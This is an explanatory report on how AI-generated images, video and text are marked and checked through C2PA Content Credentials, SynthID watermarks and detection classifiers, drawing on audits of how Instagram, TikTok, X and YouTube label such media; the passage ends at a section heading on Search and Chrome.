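# Who Decides Which Standard for Marking AI-Generated Media Prevails

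## How AI-made media is marked, carried and checked

The provenance of a photograph, video, sound recording or text is information about where it came from and how it was made or changed. Generative AI has made convincing imitations of all four easy to produce, and companies have built three methods to help people tell how media was made. Signed metadata is a tamper-evident record that travels with a file. The main specification for it is an open one from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, whose records are publicly called Content Credentials. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels, sound or word choice that a matching detector can read. The leading example is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. A detection classifier is a model that estimates whether AI made the content by examining the content itself, without relying on metadata or a watermark.

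The methods can be used together, but platforms have limited room for labels and lawmakers have to decide what to require. Which method people come to rely on will depend heavily on gatekeepers, meaning the companies and authorities that control a step media must pass through to reach viewers.

None of the methods can establish whether a picture is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security critique of C2PA, distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. For example, genuine footage of a 2019 flood can have a complete and accurate history but still mislead viewers if someone posts it as footage of a flood today.

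### One video from generator to viewer

Suppose someone asks a commercial AI service for thirty seconds of a river bursting into a railway station and gets a clip that looks like phone footage. The company that runs the generator controls the first step. It can sign a record that its model made the clip, hide a watermark in the frames and soundtrack, do both, or do neither. If the same person had run a downloadable model on a home computer, no company would have controlled this step.

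The person opens the clip in an editing app, trims it to twelve seconds, crops it to a vertical frame and lays a real recording of a siren over it. The app's maker decides whether the exported file keeps the old record, with a new entry for the edits, or contains no record at all. The crop also disturbs any watermark in the picture, and the siren disturbs any watermark in the sound.

Next, someone uploads the clip to a social media platform, which re-encodes it into several sizes so that it plays on a weak connection. The C2PA technical specification (2026) calls such a copy a rendition, meaning that the file has undergone a non-editorial change such as scaling or re-encoding. People see the same clip, but every byte may differ. The platform chooses whether to read the signed record before re-encoding, whether to keep it, and whether to look for a watermark. If the platform drops the metadata,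 that copy loses the record, which people in the field call stripping.

The platform also decides whether anything it has read becomes an AI label in the feed, and whether that label appears on the video or behind a menu. Finally, the makers of the viewer's browser and phone could build in a check that does not rely on the platform. If a viewer records the screen and forwards the recording in a messaging app, the phone creates a new file without the signed record, though a watermark in the pixels might survive.

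A genuine clip would take the same route, except that the camera or phone maker would control the first step and could sign the footage as the sensor recorded it (capture authentication). Governments operate none of these steps, but they can impose duties on every company along the route.

### Signed metadata

Image files have long carried unsigned metadata, commonly in the IPTC fields, a standard set of entries for caption, creator, credit, rights and source. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining IPTC metadata* that Google and Meta now read these fields to label AI images. Anyone with a metadata editor can change or delete them without leaving a trace. C2PA keeps part of the IPTC vocabulary but signs the metadata.

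The signed record is called the manifest. Software in the AI service, camera or editing app builds it, beginning with statements about the file that C2PA calls assertions. C2PA (2025) counts twenty standard kinds and requires two of them, one of which lists actions such as "created" or "edited". The flood clip's entry would be "created", with a source-type code for media that a model generated. Other assertions can identify the model, describe the degree of human oversight and mark the region of an image that AI altered, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

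The other compulsory assertion uses a hash to tie the manifest to this particular file. C2PA calls this tie a hard binding. A hash function turns any string of bytes into a number of fixed length, 256 bits in the shortest variant C2PA allows. Changing one pixel produces a completely different number, and a good hash function also makes it impractical to construct a second file with the same number.

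The software then lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a structure called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone alters the video, it no longer matches the content hash. If they also rewrite the assertion holding that hash, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if they rewrite the claim, the signature no longer matches.

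A valid signature shows only that some key signed the record. To connect the key with a name, C2PA uses X.509 certificates, which browsers also use to check websites. A certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a named company or product, and the validator (the software that checks manifests) holds a list of the authorities it trusts. C2PA chose to run its own trust list rather than use the browsers' list, arguing that media provenance is a different problem. Since January 2024, its default list has covered certificates issued to hardware and software. The flood clip's manifest would therefore identify the AI service that signed it but give no reliable information about the person who typed the prompt.

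A manifest without a time stamp fails validation once the signer's certificate expires. To prevent this, the signer can ask a time-stamping authority to certify that the manifest existed on a given date, while the certificate was still valid.

C2PA has validators grade each manifest. A *well-formed* manifest follows the format. A *valid* one also has a sound signature, made within the certificate's lifetime, from a certificate that its issuer is not known to have revoked. A *trusted* one also traces back to an authority on the trust list. A forger who signs with a certificate from an unlisted issuer can therefore produce a valid manifest, and only the trust list keeps that manifest from getting the top grade, which gives whoever edits the list considerable power. Even the top grade covers only who signed and whether the record is intact, and C2PA disclaims any judgement on whether the manifest's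 statements are true.

Successive edits form a chain of manifests. When the editing app opens the flood clip, it checks the AI service's manifest, records the result, and stores the old manifest inside a new one as an *ingredient*. The original clip is a parent ingredient and the siren recording is a component, while a prompt would be an input, the third type. The app then hashes its own export and signs the new manifest. A later validator can still check the AI service's signature, but the service's content hash refers to a thirty-second file that the viewer does not have, so the viewer depends on the app for the claim that the clip matched its record when the app opened it. An app can also remove some assertions from an older manifest, such as a location, if it records the removal, but it may not remove the list of actions or the hard binding.

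The chain breaks whenever someone edits the clip in software that doesn't support C2PA. The edited file no longer matches the hash, and a later tool that supports C2PA can only start a new chain from the file it receives.

### C2PA and its specification

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a company that verifies photos, founded the C2PA coalition on 22 February 2021, according to its archive of announcements. C2PA writes in its study of possible harms that its early work drew on use cases from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe had started, and Project Origin, a venture of Microsoft and several news organisations. C2PA published a draft specification in September 2021 and version 1.0 in December. Twitter joined the steering committee in 2021 and Sony in 2022, followed by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon in 2024 and TikTok in July 2026.

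Version 2.0, from January 2024, made the biggest change. Earlier versions let a manifest identify people and organisations as actors. C2PA removed that, narrowed the signers it trusts by default to hardware and software, and introduced the official trust list. Version 2.1, in September 2024, addressed the security flaws that researchers had disclosed by then. In May 2025, version 2.2 added a standard way to look up lost manifests. Version 2.3, which C2PA dates to December 2025, extended the format to live video and to plain text, where the manifest is stored in invisible Unicode characters. Version 2.4 came out in April 2026 and was still the version researchers cited in October.

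C2PA began a conformance programme in late 2025. Makers of products that generate or validate C2PA metadata sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they follow the rules, and C2PA publishes a list of those that pass. Golaszewski and colleagues criticise the programme and found weaknesses in versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification.

C2PA has many members, but its specification for Content Credentials is not yet an international standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists *Authenticity of Information* (ISO/DIS 22144), a draft international standard for Content Credentials, as in the enquiry phase, when ISO members comment and vote on a draft. Golaszewski and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that C2PA was neither a government nor an international standard. Adoption is harder to gauge because C2PA's figures count members and affiliates, not files carrying Content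 Credentials. C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications. Its July guide describes over 500 members and more than 6,000 affiliates as "supporting" the standard, which is a weaker claim.

### Watermarks

A watermark sits in the content itself, so a screenshot copies it along with the picture. The classic construction, the spread-spectrum watermark, spreads a random-looking sequence over the parts of an image that matter most to the eye, so that removing it would spoil the image. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) traces its use in multimedia to Cox and colleagues.

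A simplified version on raw pixels shows why this works. A secret key seeds a random-number generator, which assigns +1 or −1 to each of the 262,144 pixels in a 512-by-512 image. The encoder brightens every +1 pixel by one level out of 256 and darkens every −1 pixel by one. Without the key, the pattern looks like faint noise. The detector uses the key to rebuild the pattern, multiplies each pixel's difference from the image's average brightness by that pixel's +1 or −1, and averages the products. The average is near 0 in an unmarked image, because the products cancel, and near 1 in a marked one. If brightness varies with a standard deviation of 50 levels, chance moves the average by only about 50 ÷ 512, or 0.1, so a reading of 1 is ten standard deviations above what an unmarked image would be expected to give.

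Newer systems replace the fixed recipe with trained neural networks. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) summarises how DeepMind's image watermark works. One network, the encoder, adds a learned disturbance to the finished image. A second, the decoder, returns a score for whether a mark is present, along with a payload, a string of bits that can identify the customer or product. The version DeepMind offers to outside partners carries 136 bits. Because the encoder works on finished images, one encoder can serve all of Google's current and future models. DeepMind can keep retraining the decoder but has to keep old marks readable, since images already in circulation carry them. DeepMind leaves some images unmarked, such as flat-coloured logos, where the disturbance would show. In a system like this, the trained decoder largely takes the place of the secret key, and its owner decides who may run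 it.

Every detector needs a rule for how many bits must match before a file counts as marked. For example, a detector might check for a 48-bit watermark and report a find when at least 44 bits match the expected key. Of the 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) possible strings, 194,580 + 17,296 + 1,128 + 48 + 1 = 213,053 have 44, 45, 46, 47 or 48 matches, respectively. If each bit decoded from an unmarked file is a fair coin toss, the detector will wrongly report a mark about 7.6 times in 10 billion.

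Lowering the threshold finds more genuine marks but also produces more false matches. If re-encoding flips each bit of a genuine mark with probability 10%, a threshold of 44 finds the mark 47% of the time, because it tolerates only four errors. A threshold of 41 finds it 90% of the time, but raises the chance of a false match about four-hundredfold, to roughly 3 in 10 million. That is still within the limit for Kazempourradi and colleagues, who allow at most one false match in a million for each key. But a detector that tries a million customers' keys on every file, with the threshold at 41, would find a false match on more than a quarter of unmarked files.

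The coin-toss assumption can fail too. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the built-in detector for one openly available family of watermarks flagged more than 5% of unmarked images. According to Rijo, DeepMind avoids the assumption by calibrating its detector on samples of marked and unmarked files, and lets it give no verdict on unclear cases.

SynthID marks each frame of a video and marks the soundtrack separately, so Google's checking tool can report a watermark in ten seconds of the audio and none in the visuals. For the flood clip, it would report a watermark in the visuals but not the audio, because a real siren has replaced the generated sound.

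Text has no pixels to alter, so it needs a different mechanism. A language model usually has several acceptable candidates for the next word. SynthID's text version compares candidates in rounds, using secret pseudo-random functions to score them, and adds the winner to the text. The detector later tests whether the words score higher under those functions than expected by chance. Short or formulaic passages offer few free choices, so they give the detector little evidence.

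### Finding a lost record again

Signed metadata can hold a detailed history of a file but is easily lost, while a watermark holds little information but is harder to lose. C2PA links the two with what it calls a soft binding. The AI service stores a copy of the flood clip's manifest in an online repository and hides an identifier for it in the frames. When a copy without its metadata turns up, a validator reads the identifier, fetches the manifest and shows the clip's history. C2PA forbids using a soft binding in place of the hard binding, because a watermark that survives editing can't show that the file is unedited.

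The identifier can also be a fingerprint instead of a watermark. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the content so that near-copies get similar codes, and the validator looks for the closest match in a registry. Fingerprints require no change to the file, so they work for a broadcaster's existing archive. However, each lookup compares the file against everything in the registry. Even at a false-match rate of one in ten million per comparison, a registry of a million items would return a wrong match for almost one in ten queries for unregistered files. A wrong match attaches one person's history to somebody else's picture, which is arguably worse than finding no match.

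C2PA's list of recognised soft-binding algorithms had 53 entries in September 2026, 44 of them watermarks and 9 fingerprints, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. Because the list admits many watermarks, C2PA could prevail without displacing SynthID or rival watermarks. But with so many algorithms, a validator may need access to dozens of detectors, some of them proprietary, to recover every lost manifest.

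### Detection classifiers and base rates

A classifier needs no cooperation from anyone. Its developers train a model on many files labelled as AI-made or genuine, and the model learns statistical traces that distinguish the two. It gives each new file a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a file counts as AI-made. Of the three methods, only this one can help identify the clip from the home computer, which nobody marked. Developers have to update the classifier for each new generator, and the re-encoding that strips metadata also blurs the traces it depends on.

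According to Rijo's summary, DeepMind's researchers, who are promoting a rival method, argue that classifiers that detect AI-made media are unreliable and that even a correct verdict does not reveal which system made the file. A classifier can also guess which system made it, but the errors in these guesses at scale are easy to underestimate.

Take some invented figures. A classifier catches 90% of AI-made videos and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. A platform runs it on a million uploads, of which 1% are AI-made. There are 10,000 AI videos, and the classifier labels 9,000 of them correctly. There are 990,000 genuine videos, and it labels 2% of those, 19,800, as AI. More than two-thirds of the labels are wrong, though nothing about the classifier's accuracy looks alarming on paper. In general, if π is the share of uploads that are AI-made, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,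 the share of labels that are right is

π*t* ÷ (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

How often a label is correct depends as much on π, the share of uploads that are AI-made, as on the classifier. If π were 30%, the same classifier's labels would be correct about 95% of the time. With π at 1%, the platform would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.05% to match that.

The same arithmetic applies to watermark detectors, with a smaller *f*. At the 0.1% false-alarm setting that DeepMind used for benchmarking, the 990,000 genuine uploads would yield 990 wrong labels. With the 48-bit rule and a threshold of 44, about one such batch in 1,300 would contain any wrong labels, if the coin-toss assumption held. A watermark detector cannot find AI videos that nobody marked.

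### How many labels reach the viewer

The flood clip's journey can be put into a formula. The share of AI-made posts that carry a visible label is

share marked at generation × share of marks surviving to upload × share the platform reads × share shown plainly.

With invented values of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, the product is 0.27, so nearly three-quarters of AI posts would appear without a plain label, even though each value is fairly high by itself.

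Raising any one factor to 1 divides the product by that factor's old value, so raising the smallest factor increases coverage the most. If every platform read every surviving mark, the 0.6 would become 1 and coverage would rise from 27% to 45%. Perfect survival would raise it to 38%, and perfect marking or perfect display would each raise it to 34%. With these numbers, getting platforms to read marks does more for coverage than making watermarks tougher. With other numbers, a different improvement could help most. Difficulty matters too, since closing a gap of 0.4 may be far harder than closing one of 0.2.

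Simple multiplication assumes that the stages are independent. The formula is exact if each share is measured only among the files that passed the previous stage, but published figures are seldom measured that way, and multiplying averages can mislead. Suppose half the marked files go to a platform that preserves and reads every mark, and half to one that preserves 40% and reads 20%. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.6, but true coverage is 35%. If the reading rates are swapped, so that the platform that preserves every mark reads only 20%, coverage drops to 19%.

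Soft binding raises the second factor, because a mark counts as surviving if either the metadata or the watermark gets through. A classifier skips the first two factors. With a 90% detection rate and the same values for reading and display, it would label 43% of AI posts, compared with 27% using marks. It would also wrongly label some genuine posts, which the formula does not count. Given the same numbers, a platform that cares about coverage could choose differently from one that fears accusing its users of fakery.

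### What it would mean for a standard to prevail

In the simplest sense, a standard prevails when most files carry its mark. Google is well placed here. Rijo reports that the company said in May 2026 that SynthID had marked over 100 billion images and videos. But marks don't inform viewers if nobody reads them, so a method could instead prevail by being the one that gatekeepers run on most files. By that measure, a classifier could prevail without any file being marked. Unsigned IPTC fields could also prevail, because two of the largest companies already read them, though they are easy to fake.

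Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, but it does not prescribe a technique. Legal wording can also make it unclear which method has prevailed. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 bills and laws from the United States and the European Union, 7 of them enacted, and found their terms inconsistent. In the wider debate, "watermarking" can also refer to metadata tags and even to tools that detect AI-generated media after the fact, so a law that requires a "watermark" may be satisfied by a method that engineers would not call one.

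Finally, a mark can prevail by being the one the public sees. C2PA has had an official icon for this purpose since October 2023. But a platform may prefer a label in its own words, and a viewer who reads "AI-generated" under a video cannot tell whether the label is based on a signature, a watermark, an unsigned metadata field or a classifier's estimate.

A different method could prevail in each of these senses. SynthID could be in the most files while C2PA is written into law and platforms quietly rely on classifiers, and each camp could then claim to have won. AI developers have the most influence over marking, platforms over checking and display, and governments over law. The coverage formula measures whether people see a label, which determines whether someone watching the flood clip learns that no river ever reached the station.

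## The view that social media platforms decide

Social media platforms alone control the last two factors in the coverage formula, reading and display, and they strongly influence how many marks survive. An AI company can put a valid manifest and a durable watermark into every clip it makes, but if the platform checks for neither, people scrolling past the clip of the flooded station will learn nothing from them.

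Andy Parsons, who directs content authenticity at Adobe and is one of C2PA's main advocates, conceded part of this in 2025. He told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes keep it for internal use and show users nothing. That year, The Washington Post tested platforms with a video that carried Content Credentials. None of them kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers have to click to read.

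Platforms also differ in which marks they recognise. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from IPTC, the news-industry body that maintains the IPTC metadata fields, describes how platforms handled these marks in March 2026. Meta AI wrote a code for AI-made media into the ordinary IPTC fields. Instagram recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Google and OpenAI put the same code inside a C2PA manifest, which LinkedIn read and Instagram apparently ignored. Pinterest checked both places but picked up only OpenAI's manifests, which are simpler than Google's. The same unaltered picture could therefore carry an AI label on LinkedIn but not on Instagram.

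### Rules on four platforms

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen carried out the most thorough audit of these choices so far, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). They examined Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. All four platforms now let creators label their own posts, and all add some labels automatically.

Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require creators to disclose realistic AI content. Instagram's rule covers video and audio but not still images, while TikTok accepts a clear caption, watermark or sticker in place of its own label. X does not require disclosure. It bans some synthetic and manipulated media and offers creators an optional label. As recently as January 2026, a UK parliamentary briefing found no AI labelling on X apart from Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts.

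The companies reveal little about how they detect AI media. TikTok names its own AI effects and C2PA metadata, and Instagram names Meta's tools and industry-standard signals. YouTube names similar sources and an internal detection system, while X names no method. TikTok and X show every label on the post itself, whereas Instagram and YouTube put some only in the description. Among the labelled posts the team collected, 60% of those on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube showed the label on the post itself.

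### Seventeen files, fifty-nine uploads

On 21 September 2026 the researchers asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and a hyperrealistic video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so there were 17 files. The researchers checked each file with four free verification tools and found machine-readable AI signals in 15. The other two came from Luma, which marks its output only with a visible watermark. They then posted the files publicly from an empty account, waited 24 hours and recorded which posts had gained an automatic label. YouTube doesn't accept still images, so there were 59 uploads in total.

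The platforms labelled 36 of them, or 61%. The table splits the results by whether the C2PA checking tool could verify Content Credentials in the file before upload.

| Platform | Labelled, files with Content Credentials | Labelled, other files | Labelled, all files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 11 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | 7 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | 7 of 11 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
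| YouTube | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Total | 28 of 38 | 8 of 21 | 36 of 59 (61%) |

The platforms left ten uploads unlabelled even though the files contained Content Credentials that a free public tool could verify. X labelled everything from Grok (its parent company's AI model), Gemini, OpenAI and Runway, and nothing from the other six tools, although two of them, Adobe and CapCut, had attached verifiable Content Credentials. X seems to be using a list of accepted companies rather than supporting a format, but with one or two files per company it is hard to be sure. TikTok, which says it reads C2PA metadata, missed both OpenAI files and the one from Runway. YouTube missed the Grok and OpenAI videos but labelled Luma's, which had no machine-readable signal.

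An outside test cannot show whether a platform's behavior is deliberate or caused by a bug or an outdated parser. The difference may not matter much to the view that platforms decide, since only the platform can change the behavior in either case.

The researchers also downloaded the posts to see which signals remained in the files. The platforms had stripped most of them, but not the ones that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file, both in the metadata and as a Content Credential. So if someone saves the flood clip from TikTok and reposts it on X, the file will contain TikTok's AI label. A copy saved from Instagram would probably have no such label.

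The sample was so small that missing one more video would have lowered YouTube's score from 63% to 50%. The researchers also used one account on one day, with one bland prompt, and counted each tool equally regardless of how many people use it.

### Labels on posts that people actually see

Platforms have the best chance of recognizing AI-generated files that come straight from a generator, because nobody has cropped, re-recorded or cleaned them. To study ordinary use, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts at the end of August 2026 with new accounts. They searched for fifteen keywords linked to public risks, such as "war", "police" and "politician", and five about AI itself, such as "deepfake". After removing duplicates and older posts, they had 10,722 left.

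They drew 500 of these at random, 125 per platform, and at least two authors judged each one. They followed European Commission guidance on the EU AI Act's definition of a deepfake, which is roughly a realistic fake that a viewer could mistake for a genuine recording. They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them from the risk keywords. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried one of the platforms' AI labels. The median deepfake in the sample had 160,000 views.

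With 43 cases, a standard 95% interval for the 33% labelling rate runs from about 20% to 48%. The annotators' judgments add more uncertainty. Pairs of annotators reached moderate to substantial agreement on the main questions, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.59 and 0.69 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators counted a post as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the best fakes. Platforms had put AI labels on five posts where the annotators found no clear signs. The true labelling rate could be higher or lower than 33%, depending on how many of the missed fakes the platforms labelled.

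The sample also excludes posts the platforms had already taken down, so a company gets no credit in an audit of labels for deleting its worst deepfakes. Instagram removed or demoted the post in 99.97% of the moderation decisions about synthetic media that it has reported to the EU's public database since January 2025.

The 61% and the 33% measure different things, so the gap between them is only suggestive. It is consistent with many deepfakes reaching the platform with no readable mark, either because someone removed it or because the generator never added one. If so, a platform that read every mark perfectly would still miss many of the posts that matter most, and reading marks alone would not give platforms the power that supporters of this view claim they have. Platforms would also need to find unmarked media by other means.

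One of those means is to ask the uploader. On Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms whose data distinguish the source of a label, creators had applied about 40% of the labels in the full collection. Self-disclosure does not rely on signed metadata, watermarks or classifiers. The platform writes the disclosure rule, provides the labeling button and decides what happens to uploaders who don't use it.

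### Why the earlier audits do not form a trend

In its first audit, published in October 2025, Indicator put 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. The second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%.

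That 14% and the 82% from September don't show that Instagram improved almost sixfold, because Indicator made many files with the tools of three companies, while Rijsbosch and colleagues made one or two with each of ten. A platform that reads one company's marks well and ignores the rest would do well in one test and badly in the other. According to IPTC, YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March. In September it failed to label the only OpenAI video, which the researchers had made through the company's developer playground. Indicator also found that the device used for the upload affected the result.

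Google's generators also began to attach C2PA metadata more consistently between Indicator's two audits, so a platform's score can rise even if the platform changes nothing.

Audits of posts already on the platforms are even harder to compare. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, examined the top search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. On TikTok, 58% of the AI content in their first collection and 41% in their second had no label or disclosure. On Instagram they found only 13 AI posts, 3 of them labelled. They counted cartoons as well as realistic fakes, and on TikTok they accepted a hashtag or a line in the caption as disclosure. Rijsbosch and colleagues excluded cartoons and did not accept hashtags or captions as disclosure when they calculated their 33%.

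A second study, *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), followed 354 TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos. Of the 43,798 posts collected over a month, 55% had no label or disclosure. TikTok had labelled only 1.38%, and creators had made nearly all the other disclosures. The study selected accounts that post AI content, so the figures describe prolific producers and are weak evidence about the average user.

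Two changes do seem too large to blame on the samples. First, creators had applied all but one of TikTok's labels in the June 2025 data, but only 37% in August 2026. Second, Instagram seemed to ignore C2PA manifests in March 2026 but labelled all 11 files that had them in September. Google and OpenAI may have changed their marking between those tests, but it is more likely that Instagram started to read a format it had previously skipped. That would be good evidence for the platforms' power, because marks that already existed would have become visible to the public when one company changed its software.

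### What a label costs, and whom

If platforms have this much control, their incentives matter, and labels seem to make posts less popular. In 2026, Carney et al. analysed TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy and ran eight experiments. Disclosure reduced engagement. People felt less of a personal bond with the creator, partly because they assumed the creator had made less effort. Worries about quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain the drop. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a newsletter summary of the research, puts the loss at 7 to 8% of likes, based on 1.1 million TikTok posts. When the disclosure named an AI tool that sounded hard to use, the drop disappeared.

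Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, found far larger effects in two online experiments, in which 325 and 371 people looked at Instagram profiles. According to Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, written for Copenhagen Business School, the label "AI-generated" lowered emotional engagement with emotional posts by about 46 percentage points, and "AI-enhanced" lowered it by about 24. For informational posts, the drops were 27 and 13 points. The smaller TikTok figure is probably a better guide to what a platform would lose, because an experiment makes sure that people take in the label, while many people scrolling on a phone don't notice it.

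Some studies find no loss of engagement from labelling. Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos in their June 2025 TikTok data. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* cites a 2025 experiment with 911 people in which labels helped participants recognise AI content without significantly changing how likely they were to like, comment or share. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, tested more and less detailed labels on 105 people and found that the extra detail did not change engagement. This result is more relevant to how detailed a label should be than to whether to have one.

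Even if the 7% figure is right, the loss falls mostly on the creator. Suppose a fifth of posts on a platform carried a label and each lost 7% of its engagement. The platform's total would fall by 1.4% if none of that engagement moved to other posts, but people who skip one video usually watch the next. Creators therefore have a much stronger reason to avoid labels than platforms have to withhold them. YouTube promises in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) that a label alone changes neither how a video is recommended nor whether it can earn money. But a label that puts viewers off could reduce a video's reach if the recommendation system responds to what viewers do.

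Platforms may also choose discreet labels as a compromise, to avoid annoying the creators they depend on. Michael Wessel, who co-wrote the Copenhagen study, told Sørensen that many labels are easy to overlook, which lets platforms meet transparency rules even though users are unlikely to notice the labels. He said Meta's own figures show that about 0.006% of users, or six in 100,000, engaged with its AI labels. Viewers can, however, read a label without tapping on it. Meta is stricter with advertisers. Since June 2026 it has scanned every ad on Facebook and Instagram and automatically labelled AI-made images and video, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*, and advertisers cannot opt out.

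### Wrong labels and YouTube's answer

A wrong label brings a platform more complaints than a missing one. In 2024, photographers objected that Instagram was putting "Made with AI" on real pictures that they had only retouched. Meta renamed the label "AI info", and later moved it into the post's menu for content that had only been edited with AI tools. When few videos are AI-generated, even a good classifier can put most of its labels on genuine ones, and the creators of those videos can fairly complain if a label also reduces their likes by 7%.

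In May 2026, YouTube began applying a label itself when a creator doesn't say whether a video uses AI and its system detects significant photorealistic AI content. It hasn't specified the technical methods, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026). At the same time, it moved the label for realistic AI content from the description to directly below the player on long videos and on top of the picture in Shorts, its short vertical format. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a sharp rise in labels on YouTube posts uploaded after the launch, and the new system may also explain how the unmarked Luma video got its label.

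A creator who thinks YouTube's classifier has made a mistake can change the disclosure. Creators cannot remove the label, however, if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools or if it contains C2PA metadata showing that AI generated it entirely. In effect, YouTube trusts a signed record over the creator, and the creator over its classifier. This limits the harm from false alarms and gives Content Credentials a priority that no law required.

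It also leaves a way out for someone who strips the manifest from the flood clip or makes the clip on a home computer. They face only the classifier, and can then tell YouTube that the classifier was wrong. The remaining deterrent is punishment. An earlier version of YouTube's help page, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, warned that creators who consistently failed to disclose could have content removed or lose their place in the programme that pays them. That may deter a channel that depends on advertising income, but is unlikely to deter a new account opened to spread one fake.

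Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued at the end of 2025 that platforms would get worse at spotting AI media as the imitations improved, and that it would be more practical to mark real media, with camera makers signing pictures when they are taken. The proposal suits platforms because it leaves the technical work to camera makers and lets platforms label real footage without accusing anyone of posting fakes. Until most cameras sign pictures, a missing signature would be weak evidence of fakery, so platforms could say nothing about unsigned posts.

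YouTube already has a modest version of this. It shows "Captured with a camera" on videos that creators recorded with tools supporting C2PA version 2.1 or later, but only in the expanded description. Under Mosseri's plan, hardware companies would take over the first step from the platform, but the platform would still decide whether viewers see the signature.

### TikTok as a maker of marks

TikTok has gone further than other platforms towards shaping the standard itself. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had moved from ordinary membership to the steering committee, where it will help guide the specification. C2PA also said that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, up from the 1.3 billion that TikTok reported in late 2025. The larger figure combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own disclosures, so it doesn't show how many items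 were labelled using C2PA's format.

The credentials that TikTok adds to downloaded videos may matter more than the committee seat. Most platforms read marks and then discard them, but TikTok turns its own judgement into a signed record that other companies' software can check. This makes TikTok a source of provenance for media it did not generate. If the other large platforms did the same, a clip that one of them identified as AI-generated would still have its label when uploaded to another, unless someone had removed it.

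C2PA membership alone does not ensure that a platform will preserve or label Content Credentials. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, were already on the steering committee when The Washington Post found that no platform preserved the credentials. Two months after its promotion, TikTok failed to label 4 of the 11 files with valid credentials. X, which belonged to C2PA as Twitter until Elon Musk bought the company, labelled as many of the files with Content Credentials as TikTok did.

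### Signals that others chose

Critics of this view can point out that platforms mostly read signals that others embed. In the September test, platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads that contained a machine-readable signal, but only 2 of the 7 from Luma, which had none. Google's Gemini, which marks its output with metadata, Content Credentials and SynthID together, was the only tool whose files got a label every time on every platform. On this account, AI companies decide which signals are available to read, and platforms, which can only accept or refuse those signals, gradually catch up.

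Supporters of this view reply that platforms' refusals have been enough to determine what the public sees. Eighteen of those 52 marked uploads received no label. Adobe did everything that C2PA asks of a generator, but X still showed no label. For unmarked files, the platform's classifier and disclosure rules are often the only ways to identify AI-generated media. This argument is strongest for signed metadata, which a platform can either ignore or delete.

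This argument works less well for watermarks. Google's and OpenAI's checking tools still recognised their signals after the platforms had processed the files, so a platform that ignores SynthID does not remove it. A viewer who doubts the flood clip can save it and ask Gemini whether it contains Google's watermark, without the site's help. Few people will do this, and those who never doubted the clip have no reason to. The platform's influence over them depends on the check being a separate step, and would weaken if the phone or browser ran it automatically.

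## The view that browsers and search engines decide

When someone watches the flood clip on a website, their browser downloads a copy, which it could check for marks without the site's help. The browser could then show one symbol on every site, in place of the separate labels designed by Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and apply one list of trusted signers everywhere. Search engines have similar reach because they already copy images from across the web, and they could show the images' origins beside the results.

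Today's checkers show why a check built into the browser is attractive. OpenAI has a web page that checks images and audio for C2PA metadata and SynthID, but it detects only material made with OpenAI's tools. The UK government began a trial of Content Credentials on some of its digital content in October 2026, and Government Communications' *Content Credentials* points readers to free tools such as Adobe's Inspect website. Anyone who doubts a picture has to know which checker to try, leave the page and supply the file. A built-in check would remove those steps, and only a handful of browser makers would have to agree to it.

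### What Google has added to Search and Chrome

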